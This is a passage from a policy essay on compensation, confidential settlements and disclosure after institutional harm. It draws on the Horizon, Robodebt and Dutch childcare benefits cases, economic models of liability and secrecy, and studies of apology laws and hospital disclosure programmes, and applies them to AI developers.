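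The second settlement also ended a lawsuit that would have put the Royal Commission's evidence before a court (The New Daily, 2025). As a result, no judge has decided whether any official committed misfeasance, although Beach thought the case for it was strong, especially after the start of 2017. The public could already read the documents when the second settlement was made, so that deal concealed far less than the first.

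### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents can claim a benefit towards the cost of childcare. For years the tax authority, which administers it, demanded that parents repay a whole year's benefit over small errors, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of their own contribution. Many families suddenly owed tens of thousands of euros, and officials often treated them as fraudsters and refused them a repayment plan.

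From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to score applications for risk. The model learned from past examples of correct and incorrect applications, and staff checked the new applications with the highest scores. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and in 2020 the country's data protection regulator found this discriminatory. Amnesty International reported the following year that these staff received no explanation of why the model had picked an application.

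However, officials rather than the model set the debts, following a strict reading of the law that the highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. A simple rule and officials' suspicion would have ruined many of these families even without machine learning. The model helped select the families and made that selection harder to explain.

The affair came to light through about 300 families whose benefits an anti-fraud team had stopped in 2014 because they all used the same childminding agency. Their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, kept fighting, and in 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority and recommended compensation. A few months earlier the authority's legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, had written a memo saying it had acted wrongly and should compensate the families. Managers didn't follow her advice, and parliament saw the memo only in October 2020. By then two journalists,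 from the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL, and two MPs, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, had uncovered much of the rest. Some parents obtained their files in December 2019, but officials had blacked out most of the pages.

It is hard to say what would have happened if the authority had followed Palmen's advice. A prompt payment with an honest explanation might have led it to check its other cases in 2017. But a quiet payment to 300 families could also have ended the one dispute through which everyone else learned of the problem.

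A parliamentary committee published a damning report on 17 December 2020. Five days later the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent the authority had wronged, whatever their loss. The government resigned in January. Unlike the first payments over Horizon and Robodebt, this one came after the main disclosures, and the government didn't deny fault when making it.

The flat sum was meant to be paid quickly, and the first parents did receive it quickly. But it was large enough to attract many applicants, and the agency responsible had to check each one. Early estimates put the number of wronged parents at about 26,000. Nearly 70,000 people applied before the deadline at the end of 2023, and officials have accepted more than 40,000, so the flat payments alone have cost at least €1.2 billion. Many parents had debts, and the government had to hold off their creditors and pay off much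 of what they owed so that the compensation didn't go straight to the creditors. Parents who had lost more than €30,000 then waited years for an individual assessment, partly because officials had to reconstruct old files. Courts ordered the agency to pay penalties for late decisions, which drew staff and money away from deciding cases.

Both the Dutch government and the Post Office badly underestimated how many people they had harmed. An organisation that has spent years rejecting complaints has no reliable count of the valid ones, so it will have trouble budgeting for a voluntary payment scheme.

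### Did the payments delay the facts?

| | Horizon | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | Over 13,300 compensated so far | About 433,000 | More than 40,000 parents accepted so far |
| Machine learning | No | No | Yes, to choose whom to check |
| First large payment | £57.75 million, December 2019 | A$112 million plus refunds, agreed November 2020 | €30,000 per parent, promised December 2020 |
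| Later payments | More than £1.7 billion | Up to A$548.5 million | Individual awards above the flat sum |
| From first complaints to main disclosure | About 20 years (1999 to 2019) | Between 6 and 7 years (2016 to 2023) | At least 6 years (2014 to 2020) |
| Who forced the facts out | The group litigants and the courts, then the inquiry | Claimants at first, then the Royal Commission | A lawyer, the Ombudsman, journalists and MPs |

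In all three cases, the paying body disclosed the most damaging facts because someone else forced it to, usually with a legal power to demand documents. The large payments came afterwards. Robodebt is the clearest example, because many of the same people received two settlements for the same wrong, and the second totalled more than four times the first. The second settlement also covered more kinds of loss, and the government that signed it was glad to blame its predecessor, but the documents still clearly increased the value of the claims. A body that expects this has a good reason to pay before the documents come out.

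Payment didn't create the secrecy in any of these cases, since these bodies were concealing things long before they paid anyone. The Post Office defended Horizon from the start, the warning about averaging predates Robodebt, and the Dutch authority withheld Palmen's memo while refusing to pay. Payment could still have prolonged the secrecy, but the evidence on that is mixed.

The Post Office's 2004 settlement with Wolstenholme probably delayed disclosure, because it closed a case in which an independent expert had already found a fault, and the Post Office went on prosecuting people for years. Its 2019 settlement hardly did, because the judge had already heard the evidence. The first Robodebt settlement falls in between. It cancelled a trial in which officials might have faced questions under oath, but by the morning the trial was due to start, the government had still not handed over many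 of the key documents. A judgment in 2021 might have rested on the same incomplete record, because it took a change of government to bring the documents out.

These cases also give the candour hypothesis little support. By the time the Horizon inquiry finished hearing evidence, the British government had paid hundreds of millions of pounds and no longer disputed that the system had been at fault. Yet the inquiry's chair wrote that many witnesses were still "very reluctant to accept" that Post Office employees had known Horizon could make errors. The Treasury was paying the compensation, so the witnesses had no money at stake, but they had reputations to protect, and the police were investigating some of the people involved.

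## Economic models of payment, secrecy and reporting

Economic models help explain why the bodies behind Horizon, Robodebt and the Dutch benefits affair admitted so little until someone forced them to. In these models, a firm calculates the expected cost of each option, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, and chooses the cheapest. Real organisations also act from pride, fear and conscience, but leaving these motives out makes it easier to see what money alone would lead an AI developer to do after an accident.

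### How liability encourages care

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) models a firm that can spend x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The best level of care for society minimizes the total, x + p(x)h. Under strict liability the firm pays h whenever it causes an accident, so its own expected costs are also x + p(x)h, and it chooses the level of care that is best for society.

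Suppose a developer could spend $300,000 on extra testing that would cut the chance of a $10 million injury from 10% to 5%. The testing prevents $500,000 of expected harm, so a developer that will have to pay for the injury does the testing. But if victims trace the injury to the developer only half the time, the testing saves the developer $250,000 in expected damages, and the developer skips it. Shavell's remedy is to raise the damages. If an injurer that causes harm h has to pay only with probability q, the award should be h/q, or $20 million here.

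Under a negligence rule, the firm pays only if its care fell below the standard the court sets. If courts set the right standard, the firm meets it and pays nothing, so it has no reason to consider the accidents that happen despite its care when it decides how widely to sell. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* explains that a careful party expands a risky activity until doing more brings it no further benefit, although it would be better for society if it stopped once the added benefit no longer covered the added accident losses. The same problem arises with any conduct that courts find hard to include in the standard, such as research and development, an example Shavell gives.

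Liability is worth its expense mainly because it makes firms careful. Compensation alone would not justify it, because by the estimates Shavell cites, lawsuits cost a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim, and ordinary insurance is much cheaper. Ex gratia payments get money to victims cheaply, but they preserve the incentive to be careful only if the firm still expects to pay roughly what the harm costs. A developer that can reliably settle $10 million injuries for $1 million each has about a tenth of the financial incentive to prevent them.

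Victims have little reason to protect that incentive, because they sue for money and nobody pays them for the deterrence that benefits the public. A victim who receives a good offer can therefore sensibly agree to keep the facts secret.

### What a victim's silence is worth

Daughety and Reinganum (1999), in *Hush money*, modeled how much a firm would pay for a confidential settlement. The firm has harmed one person who knows it and perhaps a second who doesn't. The firm knows whether the second victim exists and how strong the first victim's case is, but the first victim can only guess at both. The first victim names one price for an open settlement and another for a confidential one, and the firm accepts one of them or goes to trial. A trial is certain to alert any second victim, an open settlement is less likely to, and a confidential settlement is the least likely.

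As an invented example, suppose the first victim would win an average of $6 million at trial from a highly culpable firm and $3 million from a less culpable one. A trial costs each side $1 million, and a lawsuit by a second victim would cost the firm $10 million. An open settlement has an 80% chance of alerting the second victim, and a confidential one has a 20% chance. If the first victim thinks there is a 50% chance that the firm is highly culpable and a 50% chance that a second victim exists, the first victim's best demands are $7 million for an open settlement and $12 million for a confidential one.

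A less culpable firm that knows about the second victim would expect to lose $14 million by going to trial: $3 million in damages, $1 million in costs and $10 million in the second lawsuit. The confidential settlement also costs it $14 million, counting the 20% chance of the second lawsuit, so it is barely willing to sign. A highly culpable firm that knows about the second victim is more willing. If there is no second victim, the firm won't pay for secrecy. It settles openly for $7 million if it is highly culpable and otherwise goes to trial.

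So $8 million of the $12 million pays for the first victim's silence. Much of it comes at the expense of the second victim, who now has a one-in-five chance, instead of a certainty, of learning about the firm's role and so being able to sue. Secrecy can also produce money by avoiding a trial and by helping the first victim tell which firms will pay more. Daughety and Reinganum found that early victims always gain from being able to offer confidentiality and later victims always lose. Victims as a group sometimes gain, and firms sometimes do worse than they would under a ban because the first victim can charge so much for confidentiality. The firm's level of care may fall, rise or stay the same. They concluded that judges should decide case by case whether to allow confidentiality.

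The model leaves out dangers that continue after the settlement. This is a serious omission for AI because other people keep using the same chatbot.

Daughety and Reinganum use the example of a chemical leak at a Xerox plant near Webster, New York. Xerox told residents about the leak and assured them that it posed no long-term health risk. Two families later sued over illnesses that included a rare cancer in a teenage girl. In 1988 Xerox paid them about $4.75 million and relocated them without admitting liability. The judge sealed the records and barred the parties from discussing the matter. The neighbours knew about the leak, but the settlement hid the evidence that might have led them to connect it with their own illnesses.

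In the Xerox case, proving that the leak caused one illness would have done little to show whether it caused another. After a plane crash, proof of the manufacturer's fault in one passenger's case is strong evidence of it in all the others. Daughety and Reinganum (2002) extended the analysis to cases linked in this way. Users of an AI model all have the same software, so harm from it is often closer to the plane crash, and a developer would have more to gain by keeping the first case out of court.

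### Secrecy and the safety of the product

Daughety and Reinganum (2005), in *Secrecy and Safety*, modeled how confidential settlements affect product safety. A firm acquires a technology without knowing how safe it is, sells the product and learns from complaints how often it hurts people. The firm then either keeps the technology or pays for a new one, which could be better or worse but whose expected safety is average. When settlements are secret, injured customers can't share evidence, so fewer of them have a case the firm needs to settle.

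Suppose a new technology costs $5 million, a million people use the product, and each mishap costs the firm and the customer a combined $100, including the expense of settling. The customer's share matters to the firm because people pay less for a product they expect to hurt them. The firm will keep a technology whose accident rate is up to 5 percentage points above the average. If secrecy lowers the combined cost to $80 by reducing the number of settlements, the firm will keep one whose rate is up to 6.25 points above the average. Secrecy therefore keeps some products on the market that an open firm would have replaced.

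Secrecy lowers the average safety of the products people buy even if it doesn't weaken anyone's legal case. Safer products cost more, but customers who can't see a firm's accident record distrust high prices, so they buy fewer of the safest products.

Daughety and Reinganum found that when a product puts bystanders at risk, firms keep unsafe technology too long under both openness and secrecy. Bystanders are people who never bought the product, such as pedestrians hit by a defective car. A firm that hurts them loses no sales from them, and it compensates only those who can prove a case. Many of the people an AI system can harm are bystanders in this sense, such as job applicants whom an employer's screening software rejects.

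Lawmakers could ban confidential settlements, but a ban would be hard to enforce. In 2002 the federal judges in South Carolina agreed to stop sealing settlements. However, unless courts also refuse to enforce private promises of silence, the parties can put the confidentiality terms in a contract that no judge sees. Economic analysis does not settle whether a ban would be worthwhile. *Illuminating Secrecy* concludes that economics does not provide a case against one, but that realistic economic analysis can only clarify the trade-offs.

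### Lower penalties for firms that report

Liability depends on victims knowing that they were harmed and who harmed them. Shavell suggests that regulation may work better where the state would have to investigate to find this out. Regulators can make their job easier by rewarding firms that report themselves.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) showed how a regulator can get offenders to report themselves with almost no loss of deterrence. Suppose a factory that spills chemicals faces a fine of $1 million, and inspectors trace one spill in ten to its source. The factory's expected fine is $100,000 per spill. If the regulator charges slightly less than that for a self-reported spill, the factory will report. It still expects to pay almost the same amount per spill, so it has almost the same reason to prevent one. The regulator no longer has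 to trace reported spills, and the factory pays a small, certain fine instead of risking a large one.

The discount for reporting works less well when firms differ in how likely they are to be caught and learn this only after the event. A factory might report a spill if it finds out that a neighbour filmed it, and keep quiet if nobody saw anything. Because the factory can take the discount when it is likely to be caught, the penalty deters spills less. In the model in *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting*, if the chances of being caught are spread evenly over a range, the best discount gets smaller as the range widens. The chances of being caught probably vary a great deal among AI developers, since some incidents happen in public and leave screenshots, while others affect people who never learn that a computer was involved.

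This approach also works better for fines than for damages. Cutting a fine reduces only what the regulator collects, but cutting damages for firms that come forward takes money from victims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, recommends making it easier to report incidents anonymously to a government database. It argues that firms and their insurers often turn to lawyers rather than safety engineers and suppress forensic findings that might prove negligence, as has already happened in cyber insurance. Anonymous reporting reduces the penalty for coming forward without taking anything from the victim.

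### An apology as a costly signal

In the models described so far, a payment buys something from the victim. A payment can also persuade people that the payer means well. *Apologies as Signals* (Ho, 2012) models a customer who has a bad experience and can't tell whether the firm is careless or was just unlucky. The firm can apologise at some cost, and the customer then revises their opinion of the firm and decides whether to stay. *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) adapts this model to late Uber rides.

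Suppose an apology raises the chance that a customer stays by 10 percentage points. A good firm makes $100 from a customer who stays, so it will spend up to $10 on the apology. A careless firm makes only $40, because its customers soon find out that it is careless and leave anyway, so it will spend up to $4. Only the good firm would make an apology that costs $7, so customers who receive one can correctly infer that the firm is good. If apologies cost nothing, both firms would apologise and customers could not tell them apart.

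On this model, an apology law like British Columbia's makes a company's apology less convincing by making it safer to give. Paying compensation as well restores some of the cost that made the apology convincing. Szanton, Kodipady and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that people tend to suspect high-status wrongdoers of apologising for show, and that reparation makes remorse more believable because it costs the wrongdoer something.

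Halperin and colleagues add that an apology can imply a promise to do better, in which case a firm that fails again may be worse off than if it had never apologised. A developer that pays the first victim but leaves the model unchanged takes that risk.

A payment signals remorse only to people who know about it, so a secret payment does not improve a developer's reputation with the public. The signal also does not reveal what the developer's software did.

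### A worked example

The following example combines these considerations, using invented figures. An AI system has injured someone, and the developer will owe $10 million if the victim wins a claim. If the developer hides the incident and someone uncovers it, the developer will lose $20 million in total, including the liability, fines and lost customers. The developer has four options.

| Option | Calculation | Expected cost |
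|---|---|---|
| Say nothing, with a 20% chance of discovery | 0.20 × 20 | 4.0 |
| Disclose openly, with a 60% chance of paying liability | 0.60 × 10 | 6.0 |
| Disclose and pay 1, offset against any award, which cuts that chance to 40% | 1 + 0.40 × 9 | 4.6 |
| Pay 2 secretly in return for a release, which cuts the chance of discovery to 5% | 2 + 0.05 × 20 | 3.0 |

Paying makes disclosure much cheaper for the developer, as the candour hypothesis predicts. The payment of 1 has an expected cost of 0.6, because the developer recovers it as an offset 40% of the time, and it reduces expected liability by 2.0. But disclosing and paying still costs more than staying silent, and paying secretly costs least, as the silence hypothesis predicts.

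Suppose the government raises the penalties for concealment so that discovery costs the developer 25. Silence then costs 5.0, more than disclosure with payment, but a secret payment costs only 3.25, so the developer pays secretly. If the government instead bans secret payments but leaves the cost of discovery at 20, the developer stays silent and the victim no longer receives the payment of 2. The developer chooses disclosure with payment only if the government both raises the penalties and bans secret payments, and disclosure is then cheaper than silence by 0.4.

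Penalties alone could bring about disclosure, but they would have to be very large. If secret payments are allowed, disclosing and paying becomes the cheapest option only when the loss on discovery exceeds 52. Under Shavell's formula, a liability of 10 should rise to 50 if victims uncover one hidden incident in five, and to 200 if they uncover one in twenty.

The chance of discovery and the effect of an open payment on the chance of being held liable both matter more than the penalty.

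| | Original figures | Discovery more likely (30% after silence, 15% after a secret payment) | Open payment works better (20% chance of paying liability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Disclosure alone | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Disclosure with payment | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Secret payment | 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Cheapest | Secret payment | Disclosure with payment | Disclosure with payment |

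In both cases the developer chooses to be open without any ban or higher penalty. But if the open payment doesn't change the chance of paying liability, disclosure with payment costs 6.4, and the developer would do better to disclose without paying. The effect has to be large to change the outcome. The chance of paying liability must fall below about 33% for disclosure with payment to beat silence, and below about 22% for it to beat the secret payment. The hospital studies are a guide to the real size of this effect.

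The example also assumes the victim will sell a release for 2. That is plausible if the victim doesn't know what the software did or needs money urgently. A victim who knew the facts and had a 60% chance of winning 10 would expect about 6 from a lawsuit and be foolish to accept 2. Once the price of the release rises above 3.6, the secret payment costs more than disclosure with payment. A good lawyer for the victim, or a rule that people must be told when an AI system made a decision about them, would therefore make secrecy more expensive.

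Finally, the example assumes that the developer can pay. Suppose it is a start-up with assets of only 8. Discovery can't cost it more than 8, so silence costs 1.6, the secret payment 2.3 and disclosure with payment 3.8. Higher penalties make no difference, because discovery would already bankrupt the company. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. One response Shavell lists is to require firms to hold a minimum level of assets before they may do something dangerous.

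### Staff, journalists and reputation

Incidents can also come to light without a lawsuit. Employees talk, journalists investigate, and a company may disclose an incident to protect its good reputation. If these pressures are strong, a developer might disclose regardless of what the four options cost.

Staff and journalists raise the chance of discovery. They also make a release less useful, since a victim's promise of silence doesn't bind anyone else. Suppose most leaks come from employees, so that a secret payment reduces the chance of discovery only from 20% to 15%. The secret payment then costs 5.0, so the developer no longer wants it, but it still doesn't disclose, because staying silent without paying costs 4.0. Leaks lead to disclosure only if they are frequent enough to make silence expensive as well, which on the original figures means a chance of discovery above 23%.

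Leaks can also take a long time. Daughety and Reinganum mention the sexual abuse of children by Catholic priests, much of which the Church concealed through confidential settlements. The *Boston Globe* exposed the settlements in Boston only after the abuse had gone on for decades.

Reputation mostly affects how much a firm loses if it is caught hiding bad news. That loss may be so large that firms rarely try. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) models firms that face lawsuits for failing to disclose unfavourable information, and argues that stricter law can be an efficient way to get information to investors. The model applies best to companies whose shareholders will sue. Many AI developers are private, and an injury to one user may be too small to interest investors.

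Customers can also punish secrecy in advance by buying less from a firm that settles confidentially. Daughety and Reinganum show that a firm might then pay an outside auditor to prove that it hides nothing, much as General Electric once hired accountants to show that it was keeping its pricing promises. The more secrecy weakens victims' cases, the less the firm is willing to pay for the auditor, and it may not be willing to pay at all. The argument also depends on customers knowing that firms settle in secret, which most were only beginning to learn when the paper appeared in 2005.

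Disclosure can also damage a developer's reputation, which the figures for open disclosure do not include. If bad headlines added a loss of even 1, disclosure with payment would cost 5.6, and a developer facing a loss of 25 on discovery would go back to saying nothing, even with secret payments banned.

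## Experiments on apologies and studies of hospitals

Without new laws or a higher risk of discovery, the developer in the worked example disclosed and paid only if an open payment sharply cut its chance of having to pay liability. Nobody has measured that effect for AI developers. The nearest evidence comes from psychology experiments that asked people how they would respond to an apology after an imaginary accident, and from studies of real malpractice claims after American states passed laws protecting apologies or hospitals began to admit their errors.

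### Apologies after imaginary accidents

*Apologies and Law* (Robbennolt, 2024) reviews research showing that apologies can forestall lawsuits and affect how they settle. Robbennolt's own experiments, first published in 2003, used an invented accident. In the first, 145 staff at a university read that a neighbour, cycling too fast and reaching for a water bottle, had hit them and broken their arm. The arm needed surgery, and the neighbour offered to cover their out-of-pocket costs. Some participants read that the neighbour didn't apologise, some read a partial apology that expressed only sympathy, and some read a full apology in which the neighbour also said the accident was "all my fault".

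| | Would accept the offer | Would reject it | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No apology | 52% | 43% | 5% |
| Partial apology | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| Full apology | 73% | 13–14% | 13–14% |

The full apology helped, and the partial one mostly left people undecided. But each group had only about 21 people, so the rise from 52% to 73% represents four or five people. The shift from rejecting to accepting after a full apology had a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

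Robbennolt also varied what participants knew about the law. In some versions a second neighbour, a lawyer, explained that a court could hear the apology as evidence, and in others that it couldn't. Participants noticed the difference, and thought an unprotected apology was less likely to be an attempt to avoid a lawsuit. But they rated both kinds as equally sincere and were about as likely to settle after either. The signalling model of apologies predicts that a legally protected apology will persuade people less. This experiment found no sign of that, although its groups were too small to rule out a modest effect.

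A second experiment, with 361 people, varied how badly the cyclist had hurt the participant and how clear it was who was at fault. This time apologies had no detectable effect on whether people would settle, but the severity of the injury had a large effect. A full apology still improved opinions of the cyclist, and participants thought a cyclist who gave one was more moral and more likely to be careful in future. A partial apology, which offered only sympathy, did some good when the injury was minor or the fault unclear. When the evidence of fault was strong, participants felt less sympathy for a cyclist who gave a partial apology than for one who said nothing, and thought that cyclist less likely to be careful in future. An AI developer is in the situation where sympathy alone does worst when its logs plainly show that its system failed and the user is badly hurt.

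In a later study of more than 550 people, apologies generally lowered the sum participants asked for, and apologies that accepted fault lowered it more, the University of Illinois News Bureau reported. The result again depended on the apology's wording and the facts of the accident. Robbennolt (2006) makes the same point in *Apologies and Settlement Levers*.

These experiments varied the apology and kept the money the same. Murtagh and colleagues instead varied the compensation, in a study of medical errors. *Patients at the centre after a health care incident*, a review of hospital strategies, found two studies of hospital disclosure-and-payment programmes, including this one. Murtagh's participants read that a hospital had disclosed an error, apologised, and offered no compensation, limited compensation or full compensation. Most wanted compensation. But a full offer didn't make them less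 likely to consult a lawyer, and it made them more likely to think that the hospital had apologised to avoid a lawsuit. So a developer can't assume that a larger payment will make its explanation more believable. It may do better to explain first and discuss money later.

All of these participants were imagining an injury, with no hospital bills to pay and no lawyer advising them. In Robbennolt's story the person apologising was a neighbour, and people may respond differently to a letter from a company's chief executive.

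### American apology laws

Most American states bar patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence. Legislators hoped doctors would apologise more and patients would then sue less. Because states passed these laws in different years, economists can compare the change in claims in states that had just passed one with the change elsewhere over the same period.

Ho and Liu (2011), in *Does Sorry Work?*, studied the 36 states that had apology laws by January 2009. They used 225,319 malpractice payments from the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register of payments on behalf of doctors and other health workers. At first sight the laws seemed to have backfired, because the number of paid claims rose by 14–15% and total payouts by 20–27%.

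Ho and Liu argue that most of this rise came from cases settling sooner. A claim enters the data only when someone pays it, and the average claim took almost four years. If a law shortens that wait, more payments appear in the first few years even if no more patients sue. Their evidence is that the rise faded with time. In the four states they studied that had laws before 2002, they found no significant increase for incidents old enough to have had eight years to settle. Paid claims for minor injuries, which settle fast enough for the data to include most of them, fell by 16–18% after the laws. Cases involving the most severe injuries settled about 19% faster, and payments fell by roughly $55,000 to $73,000 each. *What's an Apology Worth?*, a companion paper by Ho and Liu, estimates that apologising to a patient reduces the average payout by $32,000.

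Ho and Liu checked these results by pretending that each state had passed its law three years earlier, and found no effect, as one would expect if the laws caused the change. But the study has two serious gaps: its data don't show whether any doctor apologised, and they omit every claim that ended without a payment. Ho and Liu also found almost no change in what doctors paid for malpractice insurance.

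McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) used confidential records from a large malpractice insurer. The data covered about 90% of the doctors in one specialty, which they couldn't name, from 2004 to 2011, and included claims that ended without payment. Apology laws had no substantial effect on claims or payments for doctors who performed surgery. For the other doctors, the laws made each claim 46% more likely to become a lawsuit and more than doubled payouts, while the number of claims stayed the same, according to Vanderbilt University's *So-Called 'Apology Laws' Lead to More Malpractice Lawsuits*.

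#### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement may come from the data. Ho and Liu studied all specialties but only paid claims, whereas McMichael and colleagues studied nearly all claims in a single specialty. If the laws led to more lawsuits that patients lost, only the second study would have counted them.

The difference between surgeons and other doctors suggests another explanation. A patient who finds that a surgeon left a sponge inside them knows that someone made a mistake, but a patient whose illness gets worse after a doctor overlooked a symptom may blame bad luck. An apology can calm the first patient, who was already angry, while the second may learn from it that there is something to sue over. Ho and Liu's model allowed for the possibility that better-informed patients sue more often. Both studies could therefore be right, but about different patients.

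The wording of the laws may matter too. Most protect only expressions of sympathy, so they encourage the kind of apology that did least well in Robbennolt's experiments. Ho and Liu found no difference between the effects of these laws and those that also protect admissions of fault, but they had very few of the second kind to compare. In the game-theory model in *Why do apology laws fail* (2021), the laws encourage settlement, as intended, but also have an unintended effect.

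If apology laws made doctors less afraid of lawsuits, doctors might practise less defensive medicine, which means ordering tests and treatments for their own legal protection. McMichael (2019), in *The Failure of "Sorry"*, looked for this effect in 1.6 million hospital stays for heart attacks between 1999 and 2011. Doctors in states with apology laws treated patients no less intensively, and their patients stayed in hospital longer. He concludes that doctors shouldn't apologise unless they have been trained in how to do it. The result suggests that changing a rule of evidence may not be enough to change how people behave when they fear being sued.

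McMichael and his co-authors count the extra lawsuits as a failure, because legislators wanted fewer. Some of them may be a success for disclosure, since they came from patients who would otherwise not have known that a doctor had harmed them. Either way, the finding counts against the candour hypothesis, which depends on disclosure becoming cheaper. People harmed by AI systems are often more like the patient with the overlooked symptom than the one with the sponge, because they may not know that a system was involved.

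### Michigan's disclosure programme

Apology laws only make it safer to talk. Some hospitals have gone further and promised to investigate errors, explain them to patients and offer compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. An early example was a veterans' hospital in Lexington, Kentucky, which went from the highest quarter of similar hospitals for malpractice payments to the lowest quarter within nine years. The most copied programme is the University of Michigan Health System's, which began in July 2001.

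*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) describes how a hospital's disclosure programme works. Previously, the hospital usually sent a claim to defence lawyers, and a committee eventually decided whether to settle. Now risk managers with clinical experience investigate first, and they learn of injuries from staff as well as from patients and patients' lawyers. If they find an error, the hospital admits fault and offers compensation; otherwise it explains its reasoning to the patient and fights the claim if necessary. By 2003 the hospital had also tied these investigations to its work on preventing errors.

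Michigan admits fault when it pays, so these payments are not ex gratia. The closest thing in the study to an ex gratia payment is what the hospital calls service recovery, in which a patient without a lawyer receives less than $5,000, mainly to restore good relations. Kachalia and colleagues excluded those 33 cases. The best-known evidence for paying early therefore comes from payments made with an admission of fault.

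They compared 1,131 claims from before and after the programme began.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient visits and stays | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient visits and stays | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Lawsuits per year | 38.7 | 17.0 |
| Claims paid per year | 53.2 | 31.7 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |
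| Liability costs per $1,000 of revenue | $18.91 | $7.78 |

The fall in lawsuits is large, and it began when the programme did. Before 2001 the rate of new claims had been steady. But there was no comparison group, and malpractice claims also declined across the state in the later years of the study. Claims that never became lawsuits didn't fall by a statistically significant amount. Kachalia and colleagues say that their design can't establish what caused the change, and they conclude only that a hospital can run such a programme without increasing its liability costs. That is still useful, because other researchers had used a model to predict that disclosure would raise costs.

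The hospital also paid fewer people, though one would expect it to pay more if disclosure had mainly reached patients who would never have suspected an error. Perhaps it made fewer errors because it was learning from its investigations, or perhaps it no longer paid to get rid of weak claims. The reason can't be determined from the study because the hospital's records didn't distinguish claims that patients brought from those the hospital started by coming forward. The data therefore show how the programme affected the hospital's bills, but not how many patients learned the truth because of it.

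Supporters claim that the programmes also improve safety. *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths* (Hickson, Boothman and colleagues, 2025) argues that investigations run by a hospital's own safety leader, without the delays of litigation, are more likely to reveal dangerous practices and badly behaved staff. Richard Boothman co-wrote the Michigan study and now has a consulting firm, so he isn't a neutral judge. The argument is plausible, though, because defence lawyers have little reason to ask what would prevent the next injury.

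### Illinois, Massachusetts and beyond

Researchers at the University of Illinois's hospital in Chicago, which adopted a programme called the Seven Pillars in 2006, measured something closer to disclosure. The National Academy of Medicine's *More hospitals begin to apply lessons from seven pillars process* describes how the hospital handled the death of a patient named Ballog after surgery. Staff suspected a fatal error, investigated, told the family what they had found and apologised. The hospital paid a settlement for her young children and changed its anaesthesia procedures.

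In *The "Seven Pillars" response to patient safety incidents*, Lambert, Centomani, Smith and their colleagues (2016) compared levels and trends before and after the programme, using the hospital's records from 2002 to 2014. Staff filed nearly twice as many incident reports after it began, and patients brought about half as many claims. AHRQ, the US government agency that funds research on health care quality, published separate figures for an extension of the programme. Incident reports rose by 52%, lawsuits fell by 47%, and the average time to close a claim fell from 4 to 2.4 years.

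This is the strongest support for the candour hypothesis. After a hospital committed to telling patients the truth and compensating them, its staff reported many more incidents. Hospital incident reports usually include near misses, so the rise also suggests that habits formed in handling injuries can spread to events that hurt nobody.

But payment was only one part of the programme. A hospital that tells its staff to report incidents, trains them and reviews their reports will probably receive more reports even if it never pays a patient. AHRQ notes that hospitals in another project it funded were running several safety initiatives at once. The Illinois study also had no comparison hospital, and Lambert's team counted reports, not errors, so the results don't show what share of errors staff reported. The extra reports went to the hospital's own safety department, so they are evidence that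 staff became more open with their employer, which doesn't necessarily mean that the employer became more open with regulators or the public.

Studies in Massachusetts were more careful and found smaller effects. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, and her colleagues followed similar programmes at two teaching hospitals and two community hospitals from 2013 to 2015. About 91% of the events that staff handled under the programme didn't qualify for compensation. When the hospitals did pay, the median amount was $75,000, and only 5% of events led to a claim or lawsuit. In 2018 members of the same group compared the four hospitals with similar ones that had no programme. New claims and legal defence costs followed a better trend at some of the four. The programmes made no significant difference to how many claims resulted in compensation, to total liability costs or to the time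 claims took, and none of the hospitals did worse.

Most of the people these hospitals owed an explanation didn't qualify for money, so a developer that contacts people only when it intends to pay them would fail to inform most of those it owes an explanation.

These results can be applied to the worked example, in which a developer that disclosed without paying had a 60% chance of paying liability. The table is based on the assumption that an open payment would reduce that chance by the same proportion as lawsuits fell at the hospitals. For Massachusetts, it uses the finding that the rate of compensated claims did not change significantly.

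| | Change after the programme | Chance of paying liability | Expected cost of disclosing and paying | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Lawsuits down 65% | 21% | 2.9 | Disclosing and paying |
| Illinois | Lawsuits down 47% | 32% | 3.9 | Paying secretly (3.0) |
| Massachusetts | No significant change in compensated claims | 60% | 6.4 | Paying secretly (3.0) |

Openness is only just the cheapest option on the Michigan result, and the study's margin of error includes values at which silence, at a cost of 4.0, would be cheaper. On the Illinois figures, disclosing and paying costs slightly less than silence but clearly more than a secret payment. The Massachusetts study, the only one of the three with comparison hospitals, gives the developer no financial reason to pay openly. These calculations are rough because lawsuits per patient aren't the same as the chance of paying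 for one disclosed incident. They still suggest that a firm acting only on cost would not reliably choose openness, even if paying worked as well for it as it did for hospitals.

Hospitals that are open with a patient do not always let the patient tell others what happened. William Sage and colleagues examined 124 malpractice settlements that the University of Texas System made between 2001 and 2012, and found confidentiality clauses in 110 of them. Nearly half of those clauses forbade the patient to disclose the facts of the case, and about a quarter forbade reporting it to regulators. Yet the University of Texas was one of four recipients of federal grants to set up disclosure programmes modelled on Michigan's, according to AHRQ.

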